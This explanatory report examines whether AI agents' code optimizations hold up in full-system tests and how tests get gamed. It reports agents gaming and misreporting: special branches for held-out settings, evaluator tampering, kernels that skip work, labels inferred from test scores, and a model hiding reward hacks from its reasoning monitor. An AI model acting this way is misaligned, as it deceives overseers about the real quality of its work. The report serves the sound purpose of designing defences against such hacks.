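An agent can learn to pass a full-system check if it keeps receiving the results. When the photo company first runs its batch test on a new resizing function, the agent that wrote the function has no information about that test. If the company reports the result and asks for another version, the agent learns a little about the test. After fifty rounds, the function may suit the test batch better than it suits customers' uploads.

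### How a test loses its independence

A test gives a fair estimate of a program's performance if the programmer wrote the program without using the test's results. Suppose the company's test batch contains unusually many tall photographs. An agent tries two versions of the resizing function, one slightly faster on tall pictures and the other on wide ones. The version that is faster on tall pictures scores better, and the agent builds on it. The result has given the agent information about the photographs, even though it never sees them.

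This is adaptive reuse, which means using test results to shape new versions and then testing those versions on the same data. Repeating the timing runs does not solve the problem, because every run uses the same photographs.

Analysts often set some data aside to check their findings, but the usual statistical guarantees fail if they keep consulting those data while revising their analysis. *The Reusable Holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes ways to restore the guarantees under this adaptive reuse. Gallego applies the same reasoning to agents that write programs.

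### How far a reused test can mislead

Gallego first calculates how far a program's true performance could fall below its test score. Suppose a test uses N configurations, drawn independently at random from those the program will meet in real use. B is the difference between the highest and lowest possible scores, and k is the number of bits of information the agent has received from the test. A yes-or-no answer is one bit. The margin of error is

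r = B·√(((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2N)).

The probability that the program's true average score is more than r below its test score is at most β.

The proof counts the programs that the agent could possibly submit. After k yes-or-no answers, the agent can have seen at most 2ᵏ different sequences of answers. If its own random choices are fixed in advance, each sequence leads to one particular program. All the programs it could submit at any stage therefore form a list of at most 2ᵏ⁺¹, which does not depend on the test configurations. For any one program on the list, the chance that the test overrates it by more than r is at most e^(−2Nr²/B²). Multiplying this by the length of the list gives the total risk:

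2ᵏ⁺¹ × e^(−2Nr²/B²) = β.

Solving for r gives the formula. The argument makes no assumption about the agent's intentions or skill.

Gallego works through a search with ten rounds, in which the agent learns only whether each new kernel beat the current best. With ten bits, three configurations and β = 0.05, the margin is

r = B·√((11 × 0.693 + 3.00) / 6) ≈ 1.33B.

No score can be wrong by more than B, so this guarantees nothing. Reducing the margin to 0.1B would take about 530 configurations.

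Much of the problem is that the test is small. With three configurations, the margin would be 0.78B even without feedback. With 530, ten bits of feedback raise the margin only from 0.06B to 0.10B. But Gallego's searches returned much more than one bit per round. The models saw a speed for each of the three configurations, and if each speed counts as 64 bits, ten rounds return 1,920 bits. A margin of 0.1B would then require about 67,000 configurations.

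These figures describe the worst case. Many of the 64 bits in a measured speed are noise, and a model is unlikely to use all the others. Gallego also chose his three configurations by hand instead of drawing them at random, so the formula does not strictly apply to his experiments. Most of his winning kernels stayed faster in the held-out setting.

### Learning a test from yes-or-no answers

Gallego also proves that a reused test can overrate a program by an amount that grows at the same rate as r. His proof uses an artificial strategy that needs only yes-or-no answers.

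Suppose the photo company tests resizing on 48 photographs, drawn at random from 12 equally common sizes. A neutral version of the function scores 50 at every size. The agent can also write versions that score 100 at one size and 0 at another. It pairs up the sizes and, for each pair, compares such a version with the neutral one. The result shows which of the two sizes is more common in the test.

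After six comparisons, the agent writes a final version that favours the more common size in every pair. If each pair has five photographs of one size and three of the other, this version scores 100 on 30 photographs and 0 on 18, averaging 62.5. On new uploads, where the sizes are equally common, it averages 50, no better than the neutral version.

In general, suppose a program can distinguish m equally common groups of inputs and move its score up or down by σ in each. If N is at least 4m, then m/2 comparisons can raise the expected test score by at least

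(σ/8)·√(m/N)

without any real improvement. In the photo example, σ is 50 and the formula guarantees about 3 points. Gallego's simulation of a test this size gave about 14 points, and the upper limit r is 29 points. When there are many bits of feedback, both limits grow roughly in proportion to √(k/N), so a test four times as large halves them.

Gallego checked the proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments, taking two standard inequalities as given. They show that a successful gaming strategy exists when programs can recognize their inputs, but not that an agent will find it, so he goes too far in presenting the result as a proof that gaming is inevitable. The evidence that agents find such strategies comes from his kernel searches.

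### Hiding the held-out setting

Gallego repeated the searches for the three tasks whose descriptions had revealed the held-out setting. He ran each task with three models, once with the original description and once with the revealing details removed, for 18 searches in total. Everything else stayed the same.

Four of the nine winning kernels written from the original descriptions had a special branch for the held-out setting. None of those four branches reappeared when the details were removed from the descriptions. GPT-5.5 did write a new branch that matched a hidden setting, the 32-byte data size in a hashing task, which the model could guess because it belongs to a published standard. The model optimized the code for every size, and its kernel was 20.8 times as fast as the starting kernel in the held-out setting.

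Hiding the setting did not reduce the number of kernels that passed. Seven of nine passed with the original descriptions and eight of nine with the edited ones. In two of the tasks, every kernel passed both times, with held-out speedups of about 10 to 21 times. The results changed only for Kyber, the encryption task:

| Model | Held-out speedup, setting revealed | Held-out speedup, setting hidden |
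|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Wrong output | 2.29× |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.54× | 2.17× |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.31×, with a special branch | 0.68× |

Gallego concludes from the GPT-5.5 result that the special branch had hidden a failure to generalize. This is plausible because the held-out setting used that branch. But the other two models changed just as much in the opposite direction, and each result comes from a single search, so chance could explain the difference in speed. The fact that the branches disappeared is better evidence, because it happened in all four cases and anyone can check the code.

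### Settings that are hard to guess

Hiding a setting offers little protection if it has only a few likely values. Published encryption standards use a small number of values for the Kyber parameter, and a model can write a separate branch for each one.

A test that draws from many possible values is harder to exploit in this way. Suppose no single value has a probability above μ, and a program has special code for at most L values. Gallego proves that reusing the test can then raise the expected score by no more than

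2σL·√(μ/N).

He compares two versions of a test with 2,048 configurations. In the first, a program can recognize 128 equally common settings, and the strategy from his proof can raise the score by at least 0.031σ, and by about 0.14σ in simulation. In the second, the settings come from about 100,000 equally likely sizes and the program has special code for 128 of them, which raises the score by at most 0.018σ.

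This limit does not apply to programs that treat different ranges of values differently. A resizing function can favour all pictures between 2,000 and 3,000 pixels wide without knowing the exact width of a test photograph. In another of Gallego's simulations, with 25,600 equally likely values, a strategy based on ranges raised the score about 47 times as much as one based on individual values. Random sizes therefore make it harder for a program to recognize a particular test case, but the program can still be too specialized for the kind of data in the test.

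### Designing the test

Gallego turns these results into rules for designing tests. Testers should keep the held-out settings secret, choose them from a range too large for a model to list, and avoid obvious values. Two of his held-out grids had sides of 192 and 1,536 cells, which are not powers of two, so they exposed kernels with special code for powers of two. Other useful tests changed the distribution of the input data or ran the same code inside a heavier calculation.

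The test should measure speed as well as correctness. Nine kernels were fast only in the measured settings. All nine gave correct outputs in the held-out setting, so they would all have passed a correctness test, but eight ran slower there than the starting kernel.

Testers should also report why each gain failed, and check the kernels that passed for code written for the held-out setting.

Written prohibitions were less useful. In the polynomial task, the instructions forbade the models to hardcode the settings. Opus's winning kernel complied by reading the setting at run time, but then switched to special code if the value was 2. An automatic search for such branches is easy to run and would have found every kernel that used them, but it would have missed Opus's multiplication routine, which had none.

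These rules are well supported as explanations of Gallego's own cases, but he ran a controlled experiment only on the effect of hiding the setting.

### Limiting submissions

Another defence is to give the agent less feedback, which lowers k. Suppose a test has 5,000 independent questions and reports accuracy to the nearest tenth of a percentage point. Each score has about 1,000 possible values, so it carries about 10 bits. The margin r is 8.5 percentage points after ten submissions and 83 points after 1,000, by which point the test guarantees almost nothing.

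Reporting only whether a method passed would reduce the feedback to one bit per submission. Measured in bits, 100 such answers provide no more information than ten precise scores. An honest agent would also get less help in deciding what to try next.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues note that unlimited submissions in Anthropic's weak-to-strong study effectively turned the test set into a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods. Some agents used changes in the score to work out the correct labels for the test questions they were least sure about.

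Only a limit of about ten submissions suppressed the hacks. Under any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and the same hacks reappeared. Wen, Qiu and colleagues do not report how often hacks occurred under each limit, so ten is only a rough guide. The right number would also depend on the size of the test and how detailed each score is.

Limiting feedback cannot stop a hack that works equally well on new test data. In the weak-to-strong study, patterns in the dataset revealed the right answers, which allowed hacks of this kind. A timing test that doesn't check for undersized pictures also allows them.

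### A compiler that targeted a benchmark

Fitting a program to a public test predates AI agents. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) supplies its benchmark programs as source code, so anyone with a copy can study them. Hardware companies use the results to advertise their processors.

In early 2024, SPEC ruled against a version of Intel's compiler that had used prior knowledge of SPEC's code and data to speed up one benchmark, xalancbmk, which converts XML documents. SPEC said the optimization had "narrow applicability" and that it would no longer publish results that used it. The ruling appears, for example, on a server result that SPEC (2023) published in April 2023 and reissued in January 2024. Tom's Hardware's *SPEC invalidates 2600 Intel CPU benchmarks* reports that more than 2,600 results carry the notice. According to TechSpot's *Intel appears to have pulled a fast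 one on benchmark tests*, the ruling followed an internal audit by SPEC.

The notice does not give the size of the gain. The overall server score is the geometric mean of the scores for ten programs, so a 50% higher score on xalancbmk alone would raise it by about 4%. The case is a useful precedent because xalancbmk is based on a real application. Its code and data were public and stayed the same for years, so timing the complete program did not prevent an optimization aimed at it. The notice makes no finding about what Intel's engineers intended.

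SPEC (2020) required optimizations for its CPU 2017 suites to improve a class of programs larger than the suites. It also acknowledged that legitimate optimizations can be hard to distinguish from benchmark-specific ones.

SPEC adopted a more precise test for its CPU 2026 suites. An optimization breaks the rules if it recognizes the benchmark by name, for example, or depends on information that could only have come from the benchmark. A performance gain of more than 1.75% on independently written, real-world code is evidence in its favour. The tester compares the median of ten runs with the optimization on to the median of ten with it off. If the evidence supports both conclusions or neither, SPEC applies more subjective criteria.

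The requirement for a gain on independent code resembles a downstream-survival check but is weaker, because the code can be any part of a real program. An optimization could qualify by speeding up a routine that hardly affects the program's total running time. Memory layout alone could also produce a difference of 1.75%, even over ten runs.

### Auditing, selecting and training with the check

A downstream-survival check provides different evidence depending on what happens to its results.

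| Use | What happens to the result | What a later pass means |
|---|---|---|
| Final audit | People see it after the agent has finished | Independent evidence that the gain survives |
| Selection rule | It determines which version the agent builds on | Weaker evidence, especially with a small test and much feedback |
| Training reward | It changes the model itself | The model may have learned to improve the system, to exploit the check, or both |

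An audit can turn into a selection rule without anyone planning it. If the photo company rejects a function and asks the agent to try again, the rejection alone gives the agent one bit of feedback. An explanation such as "it was slow on panoramas" gives it much more. In a mild case of the same problem, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used their withheld benchmark to choose between methods.

Selecting versions with the check is still useful, because it favours versions that speed up the whole program over those that only do well in a microbenchmark. The company can keep this benefit by selecting with one set of uploads and reserving another for a single final audit. The two sets should come from different customers or months, because the audit would not be independent if both contained near-identical photographs.

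If a search produces a function that fits the test batch too closely, the company can discard it. Training the model on the check's results creates a longer-lasting risk, because the model may learn to exploit tests and continue doing so in later work. New photographs would give the company an independent test again, but they would not remove that tendency.

Using more varied checks may not remove this problem either. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a mathematical framework for how training makes some traits more common in a model. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. A model trained on many different survival checks might therefore learn to look for whatever each check rewards. This is a prediction about training in general, not a result from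 training on survival checks.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. The model was part of a small training run, not a production system. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

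If the 26% increase is in the number of hacks, hacks the model didn't mention became about four times as common, while those it mentioned fell by only about 10%. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks at about the same rate, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

Penalizing the reasoning may not always have this effect. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper, found that adding a monitor of the model's reasoning to the training reward could make agents more capable and better aligned, as long as the optimization was light.

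Google's penalty applied to what the model wrote about its work, and a model can avoid such a penalty by changing its wording without changing its code. A survival check measures the work itself, such as how long a batch of photographs takes to finish. To earn the reward without improving the system, the model would have to exploit something the check leaves out, such as picture quality. Google's results therefore do not show how often training on a survival check would lead to gaming. They do give the photo company a reason to keep the model's written reasoning out of the reward, so that reviewers can still use it to investigate a suspicious gain.

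## How small a gain can a full-system check detect, and what does it cost?

A real gain can fail a full-system check because the check is too noisy to detect it. Many optimizations save less than 1% of a program's running time, while the same program can vary by several percent from one run to the next. Repeating the test averages out the noise, but the number of runs needed rises steeply as the gain gets smaller.

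### How many runs a small gain needs

Suppose a new resizing function for the photo program is 1.1 times as fast as the old one. Resizing takes 5% of the running time, so Amdahl's law predicts a saving of 0.05 × (1 − 1/1.1), or 0.45%, which is about 0.45 seconds per 100-second batch. Suppose also that batch times have a standard deviation of 2%.

The company runs each version n times and compares the averages. It accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none (the significance level), and it wants an 80% chance of detecting the gain if it is real (the power). The number of runs per version is

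n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/δ)²,

where σ is the standard deviation, δ is the gain, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to 5% and 80%. Here

n ≈ 15.7 × (2/0.4545)² ≈ 304.

The 608 runs take about 17 hours. Detecting a gain half as large would take four times as long. The function that is twice as fast saves 2.5%, so the company could detect its gain with about 10 runs of each version, or roughly half an hour of testing.

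A standard deviation of 2% may be optimistic. *Detecting Tiny Performance Regressions at Hyperscale* (Wang, Chow and colleagues, 2025) found that repeated benchmark runs on the same machine at Meta had a median standard deviation of 5.9%. With that much noise, the company would need about 2,600 runs of each version.

Estimating a survival ratio takes more runs than detecting a gain. After 304 runs of each version, the saving has a 95% margin of error of ±0.32 percentage points, which is ±0.7 in the survival ratio. If the company measured a saving of 0.2%, the gain could have vanished or survived completely. Narrowing the ratio's margin to ±0.1 would take about 15,000 runs of each version, compared with about 490 for the function that saves 2.5%.

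### Running the versions in pairs

Some noise affects both versions equally, such as a hot processor or a busy disk. The company can remove much of it by running the old and new versions one after the other on the same machine and photographs, then comparing the times within each pair. If the two times have a correlation of r, the number of pairs needed is

304 × (1 − r).

With r = 0.9, about 30 pairs are enough, and the test takes less than two hours. The company should alternate which version goes first, because the first run may load files into memory and make the second look faster.

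Engineers at Meta had a similar problem with ServiceLab, the company's system for testing changes before release. ServiceLab sends the same recorded requests to the old and new versions of a service. Early on, one version could run slightly ahead and load data into a cache that both used, which gave the slower version an unfair advantage. ServiceLab now sends the requests to both versions at the same time.

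### Spreading the runs over many machines

A large company can finish hundreds of runs in an hour by using many machines, but differences between the machines add noise. Wang and colleagues found that machines gave comparable results if they shared a server type, processor design, operating-system kernel version and region, and had the processor's automatic speed boost switched off. The median standard deviation across such machines was 5.7%, about the same as on a single machine.

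ServiceLab looks for slowdowns as small as 0.01% in FrontFaaS, a Meta platform that runs on more than half a million servers. By default, it compares two versions of the code in 25 trials. With that many trials, it has an 80% chance of detecting a 0.01% slowdown only if the measured difference varies by no more than about 0.018% from trial to trial. To keep the variation that small, each trial averages over many requests, and ServiceLab replays only the types of request that the code change affects.

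Wang and colleagues estimate that ServiceLab missed 32% of the regressions in FrontFaaS, based on slowdowns that Meta later found in production. In an advertising service, ServiceLab missed a change that increased the use of computing capacity by 0.62%, because the change affected only new types of request and the recorded requests were older.

Meta also tests ServiceLab itself. In an A/A test, both sides run identical code, so any statistically significant difference is a false alarm. Over two months, half of the 6,783 metrics gave false alarms in no more than 0.6% of these tests, but a tenth gave them in at least 40%. Engineers also slow down one side on purpose, for example by adding a do-nothing instruction after every 100 instructions, and check that ServiceLab detects the slowdown.

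### Testing on live traffic

A canary release installs a change on a few servers first, mainly to limit harm. Engineers can stop the rollout if those servers crash or slow down. But the servers may not be typical, and they may produce too little data to measure a small gain.

An A/B test randomly assigns servers or users to the old or new version, which makes the groups comparable. Google did this when it tried its new memory allocator on 1% of its machines. Both groups receive live traffic at the same time, so a busy day affects them equally.

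A long-term holdback keeps a small random group on the old version for weeks or months after the rest have switched. It can show whether a gain lasts as the data, traffic and surrounding code change, and it gives delayed harm time to appear. Holding back 1% of servers gives up about 1% of the saving, and engineers have to keep the old code working.

The company can also remove a change and see whether its gain disappears. Developers at Meta often put new code behind a configuration switch, called a gate, that they can turn off without releasing new software. If the saving disappears each time they turn the gate off and returns each time they turn it on, the change is very likely the cause. The test is less reliable for changes with lasting effects, such as storing data in a new format.

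### How Meta finds slowdowns of 0.005%

*FBDetect* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the system Meta uses to find slowdowns in production. The smallest slowdown that developers confirmed was 0.005%. About a tenth of the roughly 800 regressions a year in FrontFaaS increase processor use by only 0.005% to 0.01%, but together they would waste around 4,000 servers.

FBDetect finds such small changes by measuring individual functions. It regularly samples which functions are active on each server, and a function that appears in 8 of 100 samples accounts for 8% of processor use. An extra 0.005% of processor use is almost invisible in a whole service, but it is a 5% increase for a function that normally uses 0.1%.

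Measuring one function instead of the whole program also reduces noise. If a program's variance is divided equally among k independent functions, each function has 1/k of it, and the smallest detectable change is √k times smaller. Real functions are not independent, so this is only a rough estimate of the advantage. In a simulation with 1,000 functions, measuring one function required data from 50,000 servers, compared with 50 million for the whole program.

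Live data also contain many temporary changes, so FBDetect passes them through a series of filters. The main ones are:

| Filter | What it removes | Share of its input removed |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary changes | Changes that disappear again, such as those from server failures | 99.7% |
| Seasonal patterns | Regular rises and falls in traffic | 22% |
| Quick grouping | Several signals that probably come from one change | 72% |
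| Moved work | Work that has only moved between functions | 34% |
| Detailed grouping | Remaining duplicates, including those in different metrics | 49% |

To detect moved work, FBDetect looks at a larger group of functions, such as those that a single code change modified. If one function became slower but the group's total hardly changed, the work probably just moved.

In one month, about 4 million possible changes in FrontFaaS led to 217 reports. Developers gave a clear verdict on 70 of them, judging 49 to be real slowdowns and 21 to be false alarms. Fifteen of the false alarms came from moved work that the filter had missed. The filter also once discarded a real regression, and a large service began to return errors for 0.015% of requests.

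If an agent moves part of a resizing function's work into the code that calls it, the optimization could look successful because the function gets faster, even though the program doesn't. Measurements of single functions also miss slowdowns elsewhere, such as those that glibc's memcmp causes in its callers. These measurements are useful for checking the inputs to an Amdahl prediction, but calculating a survival ratio requires measuring the whole program.

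### Why large measured gains tend to be too large

Suppose the company tests the 1.1× function with only 20 runs of each version. A measured saving must then be at least 1.24% to be statistically significant. The true saving is 0.45%, so the measured saving will reach that level only by luck, about 11% of the time. These significant results average about 1.5%, more than three times the real gain. With 304 runs of each version, the significant results would average 0.51%, only about 12% too high.

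The same thing happens when a company tests many changes and keeps those with the largest measured gains. Twenty accepted changes that each seemed to save 1.5% would appear to save about 30% in total, but if each really saves 0.45%, the total is about 9%. Comparison with a holdback group that has none of the 20 changes would reveal the difference. Retesting each accepted change and estimating its gain from only the new runs would avoid most of the error.

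An agent's local speedup can be too high for the same reason if it is the best of many noisy measurements. The Amdahl prediction based on it will then also be too high, so a real gain will seem to have partly disappeared in the full system.

### Dividing the credit between changes

When a company releases several changes at once, it can be hard to tell how much each contributed. Suppose a new decoder and a new resizing function each save 2 seconds alone but only 3 seconds together, because both work by making better use of the same cache. If the company installs the decoder first, the decoder appears to save 2 seconds and the resizing function 1. Installing them in the opposite order reverses these figures, so there is no single correct way to divide the 3 seconds between them.

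The company can test all four combinations of two changes, but ten changes have 1,024 combinations, which are rarely practical to test in full. Instead, the company can turn each change on or off at random in every run, so that each run provides evidence about all ten. This works well if the changes have little effect on each other.

One of Meta's advertising services tests three versions: the one in production, the latest code without the change, and the latest code with it. Comparing the second and third isolates the change from everything else developers have added since the last release.

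Even with detailed data, FBDetect suggested a cause for only 75 of the 217 slowdowns. Yoon and colleagues investigated 61 other regressions that it had not explained and found no clear single cause for 28. The most common reason was that a new feature had combined many code changes.

### What AI optimizations have saved in production

AlphaEvolve's 23% kernel speedup cut Gemini's training time by only 1%. With a standard deviation of 2% between runs, detecting that 1% saving would take about 63 complete training runs of each version, which would be far too expensive. But a training run consists of many similar steps, so engineers can compare the average time per step instead.

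Google also uses an AI system called ECO to make many small edits (Lin, Maas and colleagues, *ECO*, 2025). ECO searches for code that resembles inefficiencies Google's programmers fixed in the past, such as unnecessary data copying. It uses measurements from production to choose functions that consume a lot of processor time, and a language model then edits them. Each edit goes through automated tests and reviews by the model and a person, and Google monitors its effect after release.

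Google has accepted more than 6,400 of these changes, which together save the equivalent of several hundred thousand processor cores. The average change saves dozens of cores, probably far too few to see in the total for all of Google's data centres. Google can instead compare the resources the affected code uses before and after a change. Lin and colleagues also report that 99.5% of the changes did not cause a rollback. This is good evidence that few did serious harm, but it doesn't show that each change saved resources, since a change that saved nothing would not need a rollback.

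*KernelEvolve*, the paper on Meta's kernel generator, describes a benefit that kernel speedups don't measure. If Meta's own AI chip lacks a kernel for one step of data preparation, a separate server may have to do that work first. For one production model, this added 10 to 20 milliseconds of network delay to each request. A new kernel could remove the delay by letting the chip do everything, even if the kernel were no faster than the old code. The measurements compare two ways of running the model, so they show how much time such a kernel could save rather than a saving achieved by one of KernelEvolve's kernels.

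Meta (2026) reports that FBDetect now catches thousands of regressions a week, and that an AI agent drafts fixes and sends each one to the developer whose change caused the regression. Meta's efficiency programme has recovered hundreds of megawatts of power, but that total includes work by human engineers, and Meta does not report how much came from AI.

These companies are reporting on their own systems, and they are more likely to publish a success than an optimization that had no effect in production. The results show that AI can produce savings at this scale, but not what fraction of its local gains survive in the full system.

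### How often developers give evidence

*How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (Peng, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) used a broader sample, drawn from public software projects. The usual way to propose a change to such a project is a pull request, which contains the new code and an explanation. The study compared 1,130 performance pull requests from AI agents with 1,130 from people.

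| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Gave some evidence of better performance | 82.3% | 80.6% |
| Of those, gave at least one measurement | 50.9% | 52.4% |
| Of those with evidence, relied mainly on a benchmark | 46.1% | 57.2% |
| Project accepted the change | 54.4% | 73.3% |

Only about 42% of the pull requests in each group therefore contained both evidence and a measurement. Many of the others relied only on reasoning about the code, for example that a new algorithm needs fewer steps. Agents used such reasoning more often than people over the whole period. By the second quarter of 2026, however, about 60% of agents' evidence came mainly from benchmarks, close to the figure for people.

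Few pull requests mentioned drawbacks. Peng and colleagues examined 96 that used caching or buffering and that reported a gain in speed or data transfer. These techniques often use more memory to gain speed, but only 17 of the 96 also reported that memory use had increased.

These percentages are approximate because language models classified the evidence, and an automatic search for measurements would have missed any that appeared only in images or linked pages. The researchers did not rerun the benchmarks, so they cannot tell whether the reported gains were real. A benchmark could test just one function, so the share of pull requests with adequate full-system evidence may be far below 42%.

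*VeeReview* (2026) also found no sign that agents provide less evidence than people. It compared 1,454 pairs of agent and human pull requests from the same projects, covering changes of all kinds. Agents' changes were more likely to include matching evidence of testing, by 3.3 to 13.3 percentage points across four measures. But three of the measures rely on a language model's judgments, which researchers have not yet validated. The one measure that a well-written description cannot influence showed no clear difference.

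### Choosing which tests to pay for

The table gives rough costs for a single change to the photo program.

| Test | Cost | When to run it |
|---|---|---|
| Clean re-measurement | Minutes | For every claimed gain |
| Held-out configurations | Half an hour | For every gain that appears again |
| Composition | A few hours | When other parts have changed too |
| End-to-end | Half an hour for a 2.5% saving, 17 hours for 0.45% | For output quality, always; for speed, when the saving is worth the cost |
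| Production | Weeks, with some risk to customers | For changes that pass the earlier tests |

Running the shorter tests first saves time if they reject enough changes. Testing 100 changes end to end for 17 hours each would take 1,700 hours. A half-hour held-out test of each would add 50 hours, but if 30% failed, as in Gallego's searches, the company would avoid 510 hours of end-to-end testing.

Real systems can require far more time and hardware. Oliaro and colleagues' agents used about 6,900 hours to write kernels for 11 models. ServiceLab uses tens of thousands of machines, though it tests only 23% of changes to FrontFaaS. It chooses which changes to test by adding up the processor time that the modified functions use in production. This works like the limit in Amdahl's law, where a function's share of the total running time caps the gain from speeding it up. That limit doesn't cover gains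 elsewhere in the program, so a company that copies this method should make exceptions for changes meant to help other parts, such as Google's redesigned memory allocator.

False alarms also cost money. At Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, specialists called Performance Sheriffs check alerts by hand, according to *Exploring Statistical Change Point Detection Techniques for Performance Anomaly Detection at Mozilla* (2026). Wang and colleagues found that developers who often receive false alarms start to ignore the reports.

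Whether an end-to-end speed test is worthwhile depends on how much the company spends on computing. If it spends $10 million a year, a 0.45% saving is worth $45,000, far more than 17 hours of testing costs. The same saving on $10,000 a year is worth $45, which is less than the cost of the engineer's time.

A small company can test several changes together. Ten changes that each save 0.45% should save about 4.5% in total, and detecting that takes roughly a hundredth as many runs as detecting one of the changes alone. The company should still run each version at least five times to estimate the noise. If the total saving is much lower than predicted, it can split the changes into two groups and test each group.

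Quality checks still matter when the predicted saving is small. An optimization that saves only 0.45% could ruin every photograph, and a company can often discover the damage from a single batch.

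## How does the check compare with other ways of catching reward hacking?

Downstream-survival checks are one of several ways to catch reward hacks, and usually the slowest. The other methods examine the code, the measured time, the agent's behaviour or the test equipment. They can often find a hack in minutes, but most do not show whether a legitimate gain improves the whole system.

| Method | Evidence it uses | When it can run | Usual cost | What it tends to miss |
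|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static code scan | Source code, without running it | Before any test | Seconds | Ordinary-looking code that gives wrong results |
| Physical speed limit | Measured time and the size of the task | After timing | Almost nothing | False speedups small enough to be possible |
| Protected evaluator | Scores from a test the agent cannot alter | During every test | Extra running time | Code that skips work but really is faster |
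| Language-model judge | The code, and sometimes the tests | After submission | One or more model calls | Subtle numerical faults and unfamiliar hacks |
| Transcript monitoring | The agent's actions and written reasoning | During or after the work | Model calls on long records | Hacks that leave no sign in the record |
| Hidden tests | Results on unseen inputs | After the work | Minutes to hours | Faults on inputs the tests leave out |
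| Downstream-survival check | Speed, cost and quality of the full system | After a trial installation | Half an hour to weeks | Harm that nobody measures |

### Static scans

*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes a typical set of rules for scanning GPU kernels. A submission must contain a custom kernel, and it must not leave all the work to existing libraries, change the timing or scoring code, or overwrite its inputs.

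*Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (Tehrani, Emara and colleagues, 2026) describes six kinds of hack found while training GPT-5 to write kernels. Some submissions called PyTorch's existing operation, and some defined a new kernel but never used it. Others ran a new kernel, but it only copied data, made changes that cancelled out, or produced a result that the program ignored. The rest put the new kernel in a branch of the code that never ran.

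The first defence is static reachability analysis. It starts where the program starts and lists every function name in that code. It then looks up each function, adds the names inside it, and repeats this until it finds no new names. If the final list contains no custom kernel, the model gets no reward.

This should catch the first two kinds of hack. The other four could pass under the rule Tehrani and colleagues describe, because the kernel's name appears in the code. The analysis does not establish whether a branch ever runs or whether a result is useful. Code that passes therefore goes to GPT-5, which looks for the known kinds of hack and can also report an unfamiliar one. Tehrani and colleagues give no error rate for either check.

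A full-system timing test would add little here. Most of these hacks leave the program doing the same work as before, so there is no local speedup to test in the full system. Reading the code is an easier way to discover that the agent has failed to write a useful kernel.

### Physical speed limits

A GPU can perform only so many calculations per second and move only so much data, so a task has a minimum running time:

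minimum time = max(calculations / peak calculation speed, data / peak memory speed).

Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* calculates the shortest possible time for multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on NVIDIA's H100 GPU. The task takes about 137 billion calculations, and the GPU can do about 990 trillion per second, so it needs at least 0.138 milliseconds. Moving the data takes at least 0.029 milliseconds, but the GPU can do this while it calculates, so the minimum is still 0.138 milliseconds. A kernel that reports 0.1 milliseconds has probably skipped work or made the timer record too short a time.

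*SOL-ExecBench* calculates such limits automatically and treats a time faster than the limit as a reason to inspect both the kernel and the limit. The limit can be wrong because it depends on the size of the data, not its values. For example, if a matrix is mostly zeros, a legitimate kernel might skip many of the multiplications and run faster than the limit.

A limit is most useful against extreme claims. Wafer's *Case Study* (2026) describes a kernel written by the company's own agent, with a reported 104.89× speedup on a chain of three operations. The kernel was reading invalid data, but it passed every check until Wafer added a test of whether the same input always gives the same output. *SOLAR* (2026) puts the average limit for KernelBench's chains of operations at 21.6 times PyTorch's speed. The limit varies by task and GPU, but a 104× speedup is far enough above that average to deserve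 a closer look.

Smaller false speedups can easily stay below the limit. Even for single operations, where *SOLAR* found the least room for improvement, the average limit was 4.3 times PyTorch's speed, so a kernel that skipped half its work and ran twice as fast would usually look possible. A speed limit exposed one of Agarwal and colleagues' two faulty softmax kernels, which had a 283× speedup, but not the other, which had a 1.741× speedup.

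### Protected evaluators

A protected evaluator keeps the agent's code away from the timer, the correct answers and the scoring program. *SOL-ExecBench* runs each submission in a separate process, supplies fresh copies of the inputs at new memory addresses, and checks that the timing functions are unchanged. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* keeps the correct output in separate memory until the comparison is finished. Otherwise, a kernel that computed nothing could pass because the memory it received still held the correct answers. *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for Ascend AI chips, also keeps the exact triggers for its defences secret.

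These protections can also restrict honest work. *SOL-ExecBench* forbids kernels from using several GPU queues because agents had used them to hide work from the timer. It accepts that this ban may slow some legitimate kernels.

In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) tested two protections separately and together. Their agents trained small machine-learning models and could cheat by changing the program that calculates the score (evaluator tampering) or by using the test data during training (data leakage). The researchers ran scripted attacks 120 times with each protection and each of two language models, and the result was the same every time.

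| Protection | Evaluator tampering | Data leakage |
|---|---|---|
| None | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Separate, trusted scoring program | Blocked | Succeeded |
| No access to test data during training | Succeeded | Blocked |
| Both | Blocked | Blocked |

In other runs, where nobody told the agents to cheat, they still tried to tamper with the evaluator about half the time but never used the test data. The tampering figure combines two types of agent, so one type could account for nearly all of it. The language models were TinyLlama and a version of Qwen, which are much weaker than the models behind current coding agents.

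The trusted scoring program stopped the tampering from affecting the score, but increased the median running time by about 25–31%. Atinafu and Cohen report no false alarms in their control runs. However, the control agent never changed the code, so these runs do not show how often the detectors would flag an honest agent that did.

### Hardening the test

In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) automated the search for weaknesses in tests. They first asked leading models to cheat on 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks, without giving them access to the scoring code. The models succeeded on 323 tasks (16%).

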